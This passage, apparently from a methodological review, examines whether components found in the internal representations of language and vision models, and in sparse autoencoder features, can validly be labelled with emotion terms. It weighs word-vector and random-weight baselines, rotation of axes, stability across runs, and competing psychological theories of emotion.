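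The test does not show that Claude's emotion directions are only word associations. Barenholtz had no results for Claude on the same stories, so we don't know how much better Claude would have done. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes but the wording stays almost the same, and averaged word vectors cannot handle these. Averaged word vectors also cannot explain why a model's behaviour changes when researchers alter its internal states.

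Tagliabue and colleagues looked for a pain direction in 25 language models, and Barenholtz repeated the analysis with word vectors on the same sentences. The word vectors separated painful situations from control sentences with an AUC of 0.85–0.88, compared with 0.91–1.00 for the language models. The word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66–0.71, while the language models separated the two in every case. The language models outperformed the word vectors, but by much less than they outperformed random guessing.

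The same baseline would be easy to run for Llama's 30 components, because Llama was given only captions. Researchers could average the word vectors of each caption, pick the caption least similar to the other two in each triplet, and fit and label 30 components as before. If one of them correlated with adoration at 0.55, Llama's 0.590 would be unremarkable. Du and colleagues derived choices from simpler networks in this way, including the image classifier ResNet, and compared them with human choices, but they fitted and labelled components only for their four main systems.

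### Untrained networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found "active" brain regions because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks can fail in a similar way. It reports a test in which 300 sentences from film reviews were given to a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Several principal components of the model's internal values still correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05.

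The paper acknowledges that a correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. Its second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, trained simple classifiers to detect positive and negative reviews from the internal values of the trained BERT and, separately, of 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend.

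A classifier can read sentiment from the internal values of a network with random weights because the network preserves information about its input. It still turns "terrible" and "wonderful" into different numbers, and the classifier can learn which numbers go with bad reviews. BERT may have learned about sentiment in training, but being able to read sentiment from its internal values is poor evidence that it did.

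Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. The paper cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that these autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features even from transformers (the type of network behind language models) whose weights are random. So a plausible name for a feature does not show that the model learned the concept. The trained model's features should also match human ratings better than an untrained copy's features do.

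Vision networks pass this test. Conwell and colleagues compared all 72 object-recognition networks with untrained copies, and no copy predicted any of the ratings better than its trained counterpart. The difference from BERT may be due to the inputs. A single pixel reveals almost nothing about whether a scene is pleasant, unlike a single word, which can reveal whether a review is positive. A vision network therefore has to learn much more before its values become useful.

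Besides random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests resetting only part of the network, using a partly trained version, or randomly rotating the internal values. Rotation is especially relevant to labels because it keeps all the information but mixes the components. Suppose 30 uncorrelated components together explain 64% of the variance in fear ratings, so their squared correlations with fear add to 0.64. A single component could account for all of it, with r = 0.8, or it could be spread equally across all 30, with r = √(0.64 / 30) ≈ 0.15 each. If the original components match the ratings much better than rotated ones do, the information about fear is concentrated in particular components, and it makes sense to name them.

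### Whether emotion can be separated from content

A defender of the label "adoration" could reply that controlling for content removes too much. People adore kittens because of how kittens look and behave, so removing everything about kittens from a measure might leave no adoration in it. Du and colleagues likewise describe emotional states as products of processing what a scene means. *Seeing Through Feeling*, a review of research on emotion and vision, concludes that the two are integrated in the brain, with the same regions contributing to both.

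How serious this objection is depends on the content features used. A list of the objects in each clip is a fairly safe control, but CLIP features are not, because CLIP learned from captions written by people, who often mention how a scene feels. Conwell and colleagues found that the best CLIP model explained 87% of the explainable variance in people's ratings by their measure, compared with 73% for the best network trained only on images. Subtracting everything CLIP can predict would therefore remove much of the emotion along with the content.

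What people feel depends only partly on content. According to the theory of constructed emotion, which *Seeing Through Feeling* follows here, people interpret what they see using signals from their bodies, the situation and their past experience, rather than having a specific emotion triggered directly by the sight. Individuals' ratings also differ in how closely they follow content. When Conwell and colleagues predicted each person's beauty ratings separately, the correlation was 0.67 for the most predictable person and −0.08 for the least. Averaging over raters hides these differences, so the average ratings used for labelling probably follow content more closely than most people's feelings do.

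Researchers can also test a label without removing content. If a component tracks adoration, its activation should be higher for the most adored puppies than for other puppies, and also high for adored things that are not animals. Du and colleagues provide a little evidence for the second prediction with a clip of a child on a slide that activates Qwen2-VL's adoration component. But this is only one clip, and "cuteness" would explain it equally well.

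Barenholtz carried out a version of the first test on places instead of emotions, to find out whether Llama-2-7B's internal values contain a place's location or only its country. With everything the country could predict removed, a regression was almost unable to predict latitude and longitude across the world. But the remaining values still ordered places within the same country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what word vectors could predict lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39, so word associations accounted for only part of the ordering within countries. In a similar test of a component labelled "adoration", the kind of animal would correspond to the country, and the adoration ratings to latitude.

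## Whether the labelled component is a stable object

A label can pass every test for chance and content even if an equally good analysis would not have produced the component it describes. Extracting components requires choosing a set of axes for a space, and many sets describe the same space equally well. The choice affects every correlation with the ratings, and therefore the labels.

### One space with two sets of labels

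The table lists the values of two components for four invented clips. Component 1 is high for pleasant clips, and component 2 is high for rousing ones. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces components A and B, where A = (component 1 − component 2) / √2 and B = (component 1 + component 2) / √2.

| Clip | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
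| Sunset | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Car crash | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Funeral | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The two pairs contain the same information. With either pair, the dot product of the goal and the funeral is −2, and the distance between the goal and the sunset is 2. Both pairs therefore work equally well for an algorithm that only has to reproduce similarities between clips. But component 1 looks like valence, while B separates the goal from the funeral and might be called "excitement".

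In a larger set of clips, components 1 and 2 might be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. If component 1 correlates with valence ratings at 0.9 and component 2 does not correlate with them, then A has a variance of (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 and correlates with valence at (0.9 − 0) / √2 = 0.64. B also correlates with valence at 0.64. The clips and the model are unchanged, but instead of one component that shares 81% of its variance with valence, there are now two that share 40.5% each.

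If component 2 also correlates with arousal at 0.8, and component 1 does not, A correlates with arousal at −0.57 and B at 0.57. Under Du and colleagues' labelling rule, the original components would be "valence-high" and "arousal-high". A would be "valence-high, arousal-low" and B "valence-high, arousal-high", because each one's two correlations are within 0.1 of each other in absolute value.

Rotation alone can turn pure labels into mixed ones, so the number of mixed labels depends on how the algorithm chose its axes. This matters for claims about blended emotions, such as Du and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen2-VL and Llama use a hybrid code for emotion. They base it on counting 13 of Qwen2-VL's components and 15 of Llama's as mixtures of categories and dimensions.

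### What fixes the axes

Principal component analysis orders its axes by variance and keeps them at right angles. These axes are unique, apart from their signs, as long as their variances differ. The method assumes that the most variable directions are the meaningful ones and that meaningful directions are uncorrelated.

Both assumptions depend on the stimuli. In the example, every direction has the same variance, so the analysis gives no basis for preferring one pair to the other. If components 1 and 2 had equal variances and a correlation of just 0.01, the principal components would be exactly A and B. A few extra clips could produce such a correlation. Principal components can therefore be trusted as individual axes only when their variances are clearly different.

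A sparsity penalty favours axes on which most stimuli have values near zero. In the table, the absolute values add up to 8 for components 1 and 2 but only 5.66 for A and B, so the penalty would favour A and B. Using the penalty assumes that each stimulus involves only a few components. That is reasonable for craving or nostalgia, which most clips do not evoke, but not for valence and arousal, which apply to every clip.

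A ban on negative values rules out most rotations, as the section on SPoSE explained. It also splits two-sided scales, so pleasant and unpleasant clips need separate components. How far the axes can still turn depends on the data. If one clip has the values (2, 1) on two components, another has (1, 2) and the rest lie between them, the axes can turn by up to 27 degrees either way before any value becomes negative. If some clips have the values (2, 0) and (0, 2), the axes cannot turn at all.

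*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) treats its non-negative components as unique apart from their order. The example shows why uniqueness requires stimuli that are high on one component and zero on the others. Such clips probably exist for craving, since food need not be frightening or romantic. They are harder to find for fear and anxiety, which tend to occur together, so the axes for those two emotions may be less fixed.

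### A control that consists only of emotion ratings

One of the human systems shows what the labelling procedure does when a space contains nothing but emotion ratings. Du and colleagues simulated its odd-one-out choices from the 14 affective dimensions, so no other information about the clips could enter. Four of its 30 components nevertheless match none of the 48 terms above 0.25:

| Component | Best-matching term | r |
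|---|---|---|
| 12 | certainty | −0.188 |
| 24 | attention | −0.228 |
| 28 | safety | −0.238 |
| 30 | safety | 0.236 |

By comparison, eight of Qwen2-VL's components and 14 of Llama's have a best match below 0.25. A match that low does not prove that a component is unrelated to emotion, because that inference would be wrong for the control.

One possible explanation is that the component is a blend of several ratings. If a component correlates at 0.24 with each of 14 uncorrelated ratings, together they explain 14 × 0.24² = 81% of its variance, even though no single correlation exceeds 0.25.

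Blending cannot be the whole explanation, because 14 ratings have at most 14 independent weighted sums. If the 30 components were uncorrelated, weighted sums of the ratings could explain on average at most 14/30 = 47% of each component's variance. The rest would have to be noise or a nonlinear function of the ratings, as when a component is active only on clips that are both unpleasant and safe. The four weak components are unlikely to be pure noise, because each correlates above 0.2 with at least one other component in the system. This follows from their belonging to clusters from which Du and colleagues had removed isolated components.

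A low best match is therefore evidence against the component's name, but not evidence that the component is unrelated to emotion, let alone that the model lacks the emotions that no component matches.

### Regression on all the terms together

To find out whether a component is related to emotion at all, researchers can predict it from every rating at once:

predicted component = b₀ + b₁ × fear + b₂ × awe + … + b₄₈ × valence

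The fitted weights b minimize the sum of squared errors. The multiple correlation, R, is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, and R² is the share of the component's variance that all the terms explain together.

In the rotation example, valence explains 40.5% of the variance in component A and arousal explains 32%. If the two ratings are uncorrelated, together they explain 72.5%, so R = 0.85. The original components have R² values of 81% and 64%, which also average 72.5%. When components are uncorrelated and have equal variances, rotation redistributes the explained variance among them without changing the average. Regression is therefore a better measure of how much emotional information a space contains than a count of strong single matches.

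Reversing the regression to predict valence from A and B together gives R = 0.9, the same as for component 1 alone. Predicting an emotion's ratings from several components together is the right test of whether a model represents that emotion when no single component matches it.

Du and colleagues classified clips using all 30 components. For each clip, they averaged the component values of the other clips in each of 27 emotion categories, then ranked the categories by how close their averages were to the clip. The correct category was among the top three for 72% of clips with Llama's components and 70% with Qwen2-VL's. Rotating the components would not change these results, because it preserves distances.

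Llama does slightly better on this test even though its components have weaker labels, so the weaker labels do not mean that its embedding separates emotions less well.

Regression has two drawbacks. As with content features, chance inflates the fit. With 48 terms, a regression explains about 2% of the variance in pure noise over 2,180 independent clips, and about 22% if the effective number of clips is 218, so researchers should calculate R on held-out clips. The individual weights are also hard to interpret when ratings overlap, because a regression can give weight to horror instead of fear and predict almost equally well. Regression can therefore show that a component is about emotion without providing a name for it.

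### Principal components of emotion directions

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's principal components correlated with valence at 0.81 and with arousal at 0.66, but they calculated these correlations from only 45 of the 171 emotion words. If those words were an independent sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and 0.45 to 0.80 for arousal.

The valence axis seems well defined, since the first component covers 26% of the variance and the second only 15%. The arousal axis is less well defined, since arousal is spread over the second and third components in proportions that vary by layer. This would be expected if the two components have similar variances, because small changes can then rotate them into each other. In a layer that splits arousal equally between them, each would correlate with arousal more weakly than a single arousal axis would, even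 if the layer contained just as much information about arousal.

The replication by van der Ben and colleagues shows how much the text matters. They had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then ran both models on both sets of stories. The first principal component's peak correlation with valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of model and story set. The table gives the second component's peak correlation with arousal.

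| Model | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Changing the stories makes a much larger difference than changing the model. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal. If so, whether the second component matches arousal depends partly on the stories. The low figures are only weak evidence that arousal is missing, because the analysis covered only the first two components and arousal could be in the third, as it partly is in Claude. Predicting the arousal ratings from several components together would help show whether it is missing.

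The axes also change from layer to layer. Van der Ben and colleagues compared whole layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the relations among the 171 emotions are in two layers. It is 1 if the relations are identical, and rotating a layer's axes does not affect it. In Gemma, the overall arrangement of emotions changed much less than the first component's axis did. CKA was at least 0.73 for every pair of layers, including pairs on either side of the point where the first component stops tracking valence.

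Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the information about valence survives the collapse. This is plausible, but CKA does not prove it, since a layer could keep most of its structure and lose one direction. Predicting valence on held-out data from all of a layer's values would test this more directly.

They also compared the directions that best matched valence in different layers. For Apertus on its own stories, the absolute cosine between any two layers' valence directions was at most 0.49, where 1 means the directions lie on the same line and 0 means they are perpendicular. Researchers who label the first component of one layer "valence" therefore cannot assume that the label also fits the same direction in another layer, or that layer's first component.

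### From synthetic stories to other text and images

Directions for named emotions seem to transfer better between kinds of text than principal components do. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) averaged the internal states of each of several language models over neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express a given emotion. They then did the same with eight datasets of human writing, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays. The average cosine similarity between matching emotions was between 0.83 and 0.94, depending on the model and whether the text was in English.

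The match was weaker for individual texts. Simple classifiers that used only the emotional directions from the synthetic sentences identified the emotion in human writing 39–47% of the time on average. Averages over many texts can match closely even when single texts are hard to tell apart.

Moving from text to images changes the directions much more. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built directions for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that take both text and images, using three sets of stories and four sets of images (*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*). Within the same model, the text and image directions for an emotion had an average cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

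The relations among the emotions were more alike across text and images than the directions themselves. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best aligned five text directions with the matching image directions, then applied it to the text direction for the sixth emotion. For three of the image sets, the cosine between the rotated direction and the matching image direction was between 0.29 and 0.53, and all 27 comparisons exceeded a threshold based on permutations. For the fourth set, RAF-DB, a collection of real faces, the cosine was between 0.08 and 0.21, and four of nine comparisons exceeded the threshold.

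These results support a shared arrangement of emotions but not a shared set of labelled axes. Even a cosine of 0.53 leaves most of the image direction unaccounted for. The test is also not fully independent. The researchers measured each direction from the average of all six, so the other five contain information about the sixth. The comparison with permutations is therefore more informative than the cosines alone.

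As in the story experiment, changing the stimuli made more difference than changing the model. The median CKA was 0.99 for different models with the same stimuli and 0.90 for the same model with different stimuli. With the RAF-DB faces, for example, disgust was closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, whereas with the other sources disgust was more often near anger and fear near surprise.

Xing and colleagues also found that the first principal component matched human valence more consistently than the second matched arousal. However, these correlations are calculated from only six emotions, so a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

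### Repeating the fit

The simplest test of stability is to rerun the same method from a different random start. To compare their ten runs, Du and colleagues matched each component with the one that correlated best with it in each of the other runs. They then averaged these correlations after a Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1.

This average can hide components that often fail to reappear. If a component has a match of 0.99 in half of the runs and 0.30 in the other half, the ordinary average is 0.65, but the Fisher average is 0.90. Reporting the share of runs in which a component's match exceeds some threshold, such as 0.8, would be clearer. The ten runs also used the same clips and prompt, so they test the fitting algorithm but not whether new clips or a new prompt would lead to the same components.

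Sparse autoencoders are much less repeatable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of one autoencoder with those of the other and counted a match as shared if both the input weights and the output weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

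A feature can have a convincing name and still not reappear in another autoencoder. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well it picked out texts that activated the feature. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with it and responded to something else. It would be worth checking whether the emotion features that Wu and colleagues found among about 131,000 in a Meta model recur in a second autoencoder.

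A feature that fails to reappear in other training runs is not always noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features contributed little to rebuilding the model's internal state, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments.

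As a group, however, the unstable features covered much the same part of the space in every run. The autoencoders seem to have found the same region but divided it along different axes, which is an example of the rotation problem. An emotion label on one of these features would describe an arbitrary axis, though a regression on the whole group could still recover the emotion.

Match rates also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that the share of features matching at a strict cosine threshold of 0.9 rose with training length and reached 20% after about 200 million training examples. The share was below 1% after many passes over only 12,288 examples. A low match rate may therefore reflect too little training data rather than a lack of stable features in the model.

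Stability across different models is a harder test. Mahner and colleagues extracted 50 non-negative components from each of 162 vision models, using the similarities between the model's representations of 22,248 object images. They scored each component by how closely it matched its best counterparts in the other models, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated fits to the same model gave a median of 0.84, so even the most widely shared components matched less closely across models than a typical component did across repeated fits.

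Shared components were also easier to interpret. People could find no common theme in the top images of 78% of the components with the lowest scores, compared with 4% of those with the highest. But components specific to one model contributed as much to that model's similarity judgements as shared ones did. Keeping only the components that recur across models would therefore make labelling easier but leave out much of what distinguishes one model from another.

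Mahner and colleagues matched components by their values on the same images, which is safer than matching them by label. For example, Llama and Qwen2-VL each have a component labelled "adoration", and these correlate with the human adoration ratings at 0.590 and 0.632. Given only those two figures, the correlation between the components could be anywhere from −0.25 to almost 1. Correlating their values over the 2,180 clips would show whether the two models share a component.

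## Where lists of emotions come from

Researchers can only give a component a name that is on their list, however stable the component is. The 48 terms that Du and colleagues used come from several theories of emotion, which differ on how many emotions there are and whether a word such as "fear" refers to something with a consistent form in the brain or body. Anyone who labels components with one theory's terms is relying on that theory, at least provisionally.

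### Basic emotions and blends

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere share a few emotions with recognisable facial expressions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Ekman and Wallace Friesen tested this in the highlands of New Guinea. They told villagers short stories and asked them to pick the matching face from three photographs. According to Cowen, children and adults picked the intended face 80–90% of the time, against 33% by chance, and researchers have replicated the basic result about 140 times.

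This list is attractive because its evidence comes from more than one culture. Critics object that giving raters a few fixed options makes agreement look stronger than it is, and that people label the same face differently in different contexts. The six emotions also don't cover everything. Ekman described about 60 kinds of anger expression and later accepted a wider range of emotions.

Robert Plutchik's wheel derives many emotions from eight primary ones, with opposites facing each other: joy and sadness, trust and disgust, fear and anger, surprise and anticipation. Each comes in several strengths, as with annoyance, anger and rage, and neighbouring emotions combine, so that joy and trust make love. According to *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, Plutchik put the number of possible emotional states at 34,000. The wheel is useful for labelling because it predicts which combinations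 to expect. For example, a component that correlated with both joy and trust could be labelled "love".

### Valence, arousal and appraisal

In 1980 James Russell published a model of emotion with only two dimensions, pleasantness (or valence) and arousal. People sorted emotion words by similarity, and Russell's analysis arranged the words along these dimensions in a circle, the circumplex. "Excited" is pleasant and high in arousal, while "calm" is pleasant and low in arousal. Supporters of this approach accept that anger and fear differ, but they treat valence and arousal as "core affect", a basic feeling that is part of every emotional episode and from which people construct the rest. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes these two dimensions as perhaps the most widely agreed upon in the field.

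Appraisal theories try to explain what separates emotions that have similar valence and arousal. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event, such as whether it is threatening or fair and whether they can cope with it. Angry people, for example, typically feel more in control than frightened people. Fontaine and colleagues had people rate emotion words in English, French or Indonesian on 68 features and found four dimensions: valence, power, arousal and novelty.

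Appraisals also explain why one event can produce different emotions. A stranger in a mask may frighten one person and amuse another, because they evaluate the situation differently. Cowen and Keltner drew their 14 dimensions, which include safety, control and effort, partly from appraisal theories.

### Semantic spaces and constructed emotions

Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, argue that the old debate between categories and dimensions mixes up three questions:

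- How many distinct kinds of emotion do people report?
- Do emotional states form separate clusters, or do they shade into one another?
- Do emotion words describe these states better than general scales such as valence?

They answer these questions with what they call a semantic space. Its main advantage is that researchers can estimate the number of emotions from data instead of fixing it in advance. Cowen estimates that the six basic emotions capture at most 30% of the variation in what people reliably report feeling, and that valence and arousal do no better. But the estimate comes from reports made with much longer lists of terms, which favors longer lists.

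According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, emotion categories have no fixed signatures in the face, body or brain. Azari and colleagues, who include Barrett, compare an emotion category to a species as Darwin understood it, a population of varied individuals, none of which need match the statistical average. Similarly, a frightened person may run, freeze or attack, and the heart behaves differently in each case. Some instances of fear are pleasant. On this view, people do feel fear, but its instances need not all share a physical feature.

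If the theory is right, there is no biological reason to expect one component per emotion word. But a language model learns from text in which people use these words, so it could learn "fear" as a concept even if human bodies have no single fear response. A component that matches fear ratings is therefore weak evidence in the dispute about human emotion.

The theories also rest on different kinds of evidence. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* points out that Ekman studied facial signals, Russell mainly studied the meanings of words, and Cowen and Keltner studied what people say they feel when they watch videos. A list that works well for faces may leave out feelings that have no distinctive facial expression.

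### How 34 terms became 27 dimensions

In *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, Cowen and Keltner asked how many of the distinctions among their 34 categories people draw reliably. Their method, split-half canonical correlation analysis, works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the raters into two halves and average each half's answers. This gives two tables, X and Y, each with a row for every clip and a column for every term.
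2. Find the weights a and b that make the weighted sums Xa and Yb correlate as strongly as possible over the clips.
3. Find another pair of weighted sums that correlate as strongly as possible but are uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. Repeat until there are as many pairs as terms.
4. Count the pairs whose correlation is still significant for raters who played no part in choosing the weights.

The analysis counts a dimension if separate groups of people agree on it, however little of the variance it explains. Suppose the ratings of fear and horror have equal variances and correlate at 0.9. Their sum then covers 95% of the variance, and their difference, which shows whether a clip is more horrifying than frightening, covers only 5%. If the differences from two groups of raters correlate at 0.2 over 2,185 independent clips, that correlation is more than nine standard errors above zero. The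 analysis would then count two dimensions, although one of them accounts for nearly all the variance.

According to Azari and colleagues, the split-half analysis gave 24 to 26 dimensions. Cowen and Keltner also had a third group describe the clips by choosing words from a database of 600 terms. They looked for combinations of the 34 categories that matched combinations of these freely chosen words, and settled on 27 dimensions. Each dimension is a weighted combination of terms, named after the category most associated with it. Rotating the axes would change these names but not the number of dimensions.

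"Bridged by gradients" means that the clips spread out continuously rather than falling into 27 separate groups. For example, they run from anxiety to fear to horror to disgust, and from calmness to aesthetic appreciation to awe. So a component that responds strongly to both frightening and horrifying clips may be tracking a real region of the space that no single term covers.

A gradient in the averages can appear even if no individual rater had mixed feelings. A clip might score 0.5 on both fear and horror because half of the raters reported only fear and the other half only horror. It would get the same scores if half of the raters reported both emotions and the rest neither, because the rating vectors contain only the share of raters who reported each emotion.

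### Whether the terms create the structure

Barrett and colleagues criticised the study in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2018. They argued that because the researchers had supplied the 34 terms that participants answered questions about, the analysis tested how well the answers fitted those categories and could not show whether emotion categories exist. They called the method confirmatory and recommended a more conventional one, which keeps only principal components with an eigenvalue above 1. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it covers, and each rating term contributes 1 to the total.

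Cowen and Keltner replied in the same journal that canonical correlation analysis is unsupervised. It estimates the number of dimensions from the answers, without any prior grouping of the terms. They also objected that the eigenvalue rule does not account for how reliably people report each emotion. If awe ratings were unrelated to all the other ratings, awe would form a component with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The rule would discard that component even if every rater agreed about which clips were awe-inspiring.

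The reply is convincing about the number of dimensions within the list but does not fully answer the concern about the list itself. An analysis of 34 terms cannot find more than 34 dimensions, or a distinction that none of the terms expresses. The freely chosen words help only partly, because the analysis counts only what they have in common with the 34 categories. The figure of 27 is good evidence that these raters could draw at least that many distinctions among these clips, but much weaker evidence that human feelings come in 27 kinds.

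In *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos and everyday life*, Han, The COVID-Dynamic Team and Adolphs (2024) found far fewer dimensions with some of the same clips. They collected new ratings of about 1,000 clips on 28 graded scales, which included both emotion terms and general features. Three factors explained 81% of the variance that the scales shared, and a fourth raised this only to 83%. The three factors were valence, arousal and one they called "generalizability". They found continuous gradients too, with no clear clusters even for the basic emotions.

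Azari and colleagues reanalysed the original category ratings in two ways, with different results. In one analysis, they kept only the principal components that explained more variance than random data would, which left five. In the other, they used a topic model, which describes each clip as a mixture of a few underlying themes, and found no clear way to reduce the 34 categories to a smaller number.

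| Analysis | Ratings | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half canonical correlation | 34 categories | 24–26 |
| Canonical correlation with free descriptions | 34 categories and 600 words | 27 |
| Principal components compared with random data | 34 categories | 5 |
| Topic model | 34 categories | no clear reduction |
| Factor analysis | 28 new scales | 3 |

Han and Adolphs, who also co-wrote *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, think much of the gap between 3 and 27 dimensions comes from the criterion for keeping a dimension. Their analysis kept the dimensions that explain most of the variance, whereas Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension that people agreed on. Even the variance criterion does not settle the number, because six standard tests suggested one, four or six factors for the videos.

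The criterion also affects what counts as a good label. A component that combines "fear" and "horror" is no problem if three dimensions are enough, because the difference between them then hardly matters, but it blurs a real distinction if people reliably separate the two.

Cowen and Keltner's other main claim was that categories are more fundamental than scales. Ratings on the 34 categories largely predicted ratings on the 14 scales, but the scales left much of the category ratings unexplained. This is partly because 14 scales could never cover 27 independent dimensions. People also have much more practice naming emotions than rating "effort" from 1 to 9, which may make their category ratings more consistent.

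### Classifiers find categories that clustering misses

Azari and colleagues compared supervised and unsupervised methods on three datasets, including the brain scans described in the first section. On each dataset, a classifier trained on emotion labels did better than chance, but clusters found without the labels did not match them.

| Data | Labels | Classifier accuracy | Chance | Clusters found |
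|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of 16 people, 180 trials each | happiness, sadness, fear | 46% | 33% | one in eight people, two in six, three in two |
| Six heart measures from 46 people in daily life | each person's three most-used emotion words | 47% | estimated by shuffling labels | varied between people |
| Ratings of 908 clips on 14 dimensions | nine emotion categories | 47% | 11% | three |

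For the brain scans, the researchers checked that their clustering method could find emotion categories if they existed. They generated artificial scans in which each emotion activated its own set of brain regions, then added noise. Even with far more noise than published studies report, the clusters matched the true categories 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This makes it less likely that the method was too insensitive to find categories, although real emotions might differ in subtler ways than the artificial ones.

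The heart data came from people who wore sensors for 14 days over three weeks. Whenever the time between heartbeats changed markedly while they were still, a phone app prompted them to describe their emotions in their own words. The classifier's average accuracy was higher than at least 95% of the accuracies obtained with shuffled labels. For one person, it chose the right word 82% of the time, but the clusters did not correspond to the words. The 82% is less impressive than it looks because high accuracy is easier to reach when someone uses one word most of the time.

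The third dataset was Cowen and Keltner's, cut down to the 42% of clips whose top-rated category was one of the nine common categories. One of the three clusters mixed the six mostly pleasant categories, which were adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. The other three categories were anxiety, disgust and fear. The clustering seems to have followed valence more than individual emotions.

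A classifier can succeed where clustering fails because the groups only have to differ, without a gap between them. Suppose two equally common emotions each produce a bell curve of values on some measurement, with the same spread and with means two standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier would be right 84% of the time, but the two curves add up to a single hump, so the data would look like one group. With means one standard deviation apart, the classifier would still be right 69% of the time.

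Azari and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch and say they cannot tell from their results which is right. The categories may be real, but the measurements may be too noisy or mostly reflect something else. Or each category may be a population of varied instances, as the theory of constructed emotion holds, in which case the classifiers used whatever the sampled instances happened to share.

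Under either explanation, an unsupervised component may not match an emotion word even if the data contain information about that emotion. Methods that do not use labels find the strongest patterns in the data, which may not be ones that English has words for. The labelling step is more like the classifier, because it compares components with terms chosen in advance. A component can correlate moderately with fear even if fear had little to do with why it formed.

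The comparison with clusters has limits because components vary by degree. A component can track fear closely even if there is no gap between frightening clips and the rest, so poor clusters do not imply poor components. Azari and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run and report both kinds of analysis. For components, this could mean reporting a regression on all of them alongside the best single correlation.

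### Whose words and whose feelings

A label based on emotion ratings describes how one group of raters used a given list of words. Cowen and Keltner used their list both to search for clips, on sites such as Reddit and Tumblr, and to set the terms their American raters could choose from. For this reason, Han and colleagues consider the clips relatively stereotypical examples. A feeling with no common English name could easily be missing from the searches, the clips and the ratings.

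Emotion words do not always have exact equivalents in other languages. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) compared emotion concepts across 2,474 languages using colexification, in which a language has one word for two related concepts. English "funny", for example, means both amusing and strange. The emotion concepts that shared a word varied significantly between language families, and families that were geographically closer tended to have more similar patterns. A translation of "anger" may therefore cover feelings that the English word does not. All the families, however, distinguished emotions mainly by valence and physiological activation.

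This suggests that labels such as "valence-low" should translate better than "craving" or "awe". Cowen and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they collected new ratings of the 2,185 clips from 1,332 people answering in English and 61 in Japanese. Reports of many specific emotions, such as interest, agreed better between the languages than ratings of valence did, and ratings of arousal did not agree at all.

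The two findings are compatible, because speakers of two languages can agree that "rage" implies more activation than "calm" and still disagree about how aroused a particular clip made them feel. The arousal result could also reflect how the question was translated or the rating habits of a small group, since each Japanese participant rated 274 clips on average. Correcting for disagreement within each group would not remove either problem.

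Cowen and colleagues also counted the dimensions that the two languages share. They looked for weights a that maximise the covariance between Xa and Ya, where X holds the English ratings and Y the Japanese ones. Canonical correlation allows different weights for each table, but this method applies the same weights to both, so it counts a dimension only if ratings of the translated terms follow similar patterns in both languages. It found 21 shared dimensions. Cowen also describes an earlier study in which people in the United States and China rated over 2,000 music samples on 28 emotion categories. The same method found 13 shared dimensions in those ratings.

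These results are good evidence that many emotion terms apply outside the United States, but they cover a narrow range of cultures. Of the English-language participants in the video study who gave their country, 92% came from the United States, Canada or Europe. Only ten came from Nigeria and six from India. The participants also chose from the same 34 categories, in English or in translation, so the study could not reveal an emotion that Japanese speakers distinguish but that is missing from the list.

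## How the list of emotions shapes the labels

A closed-list label is the term that best matches a component, chosen from a list that researchers fixed in advance. The labelling rule returns a term even if the component tracks something that isn't on the list. Two teams with the same model, clips and rule can therefore give the same component different names if their lists differ.

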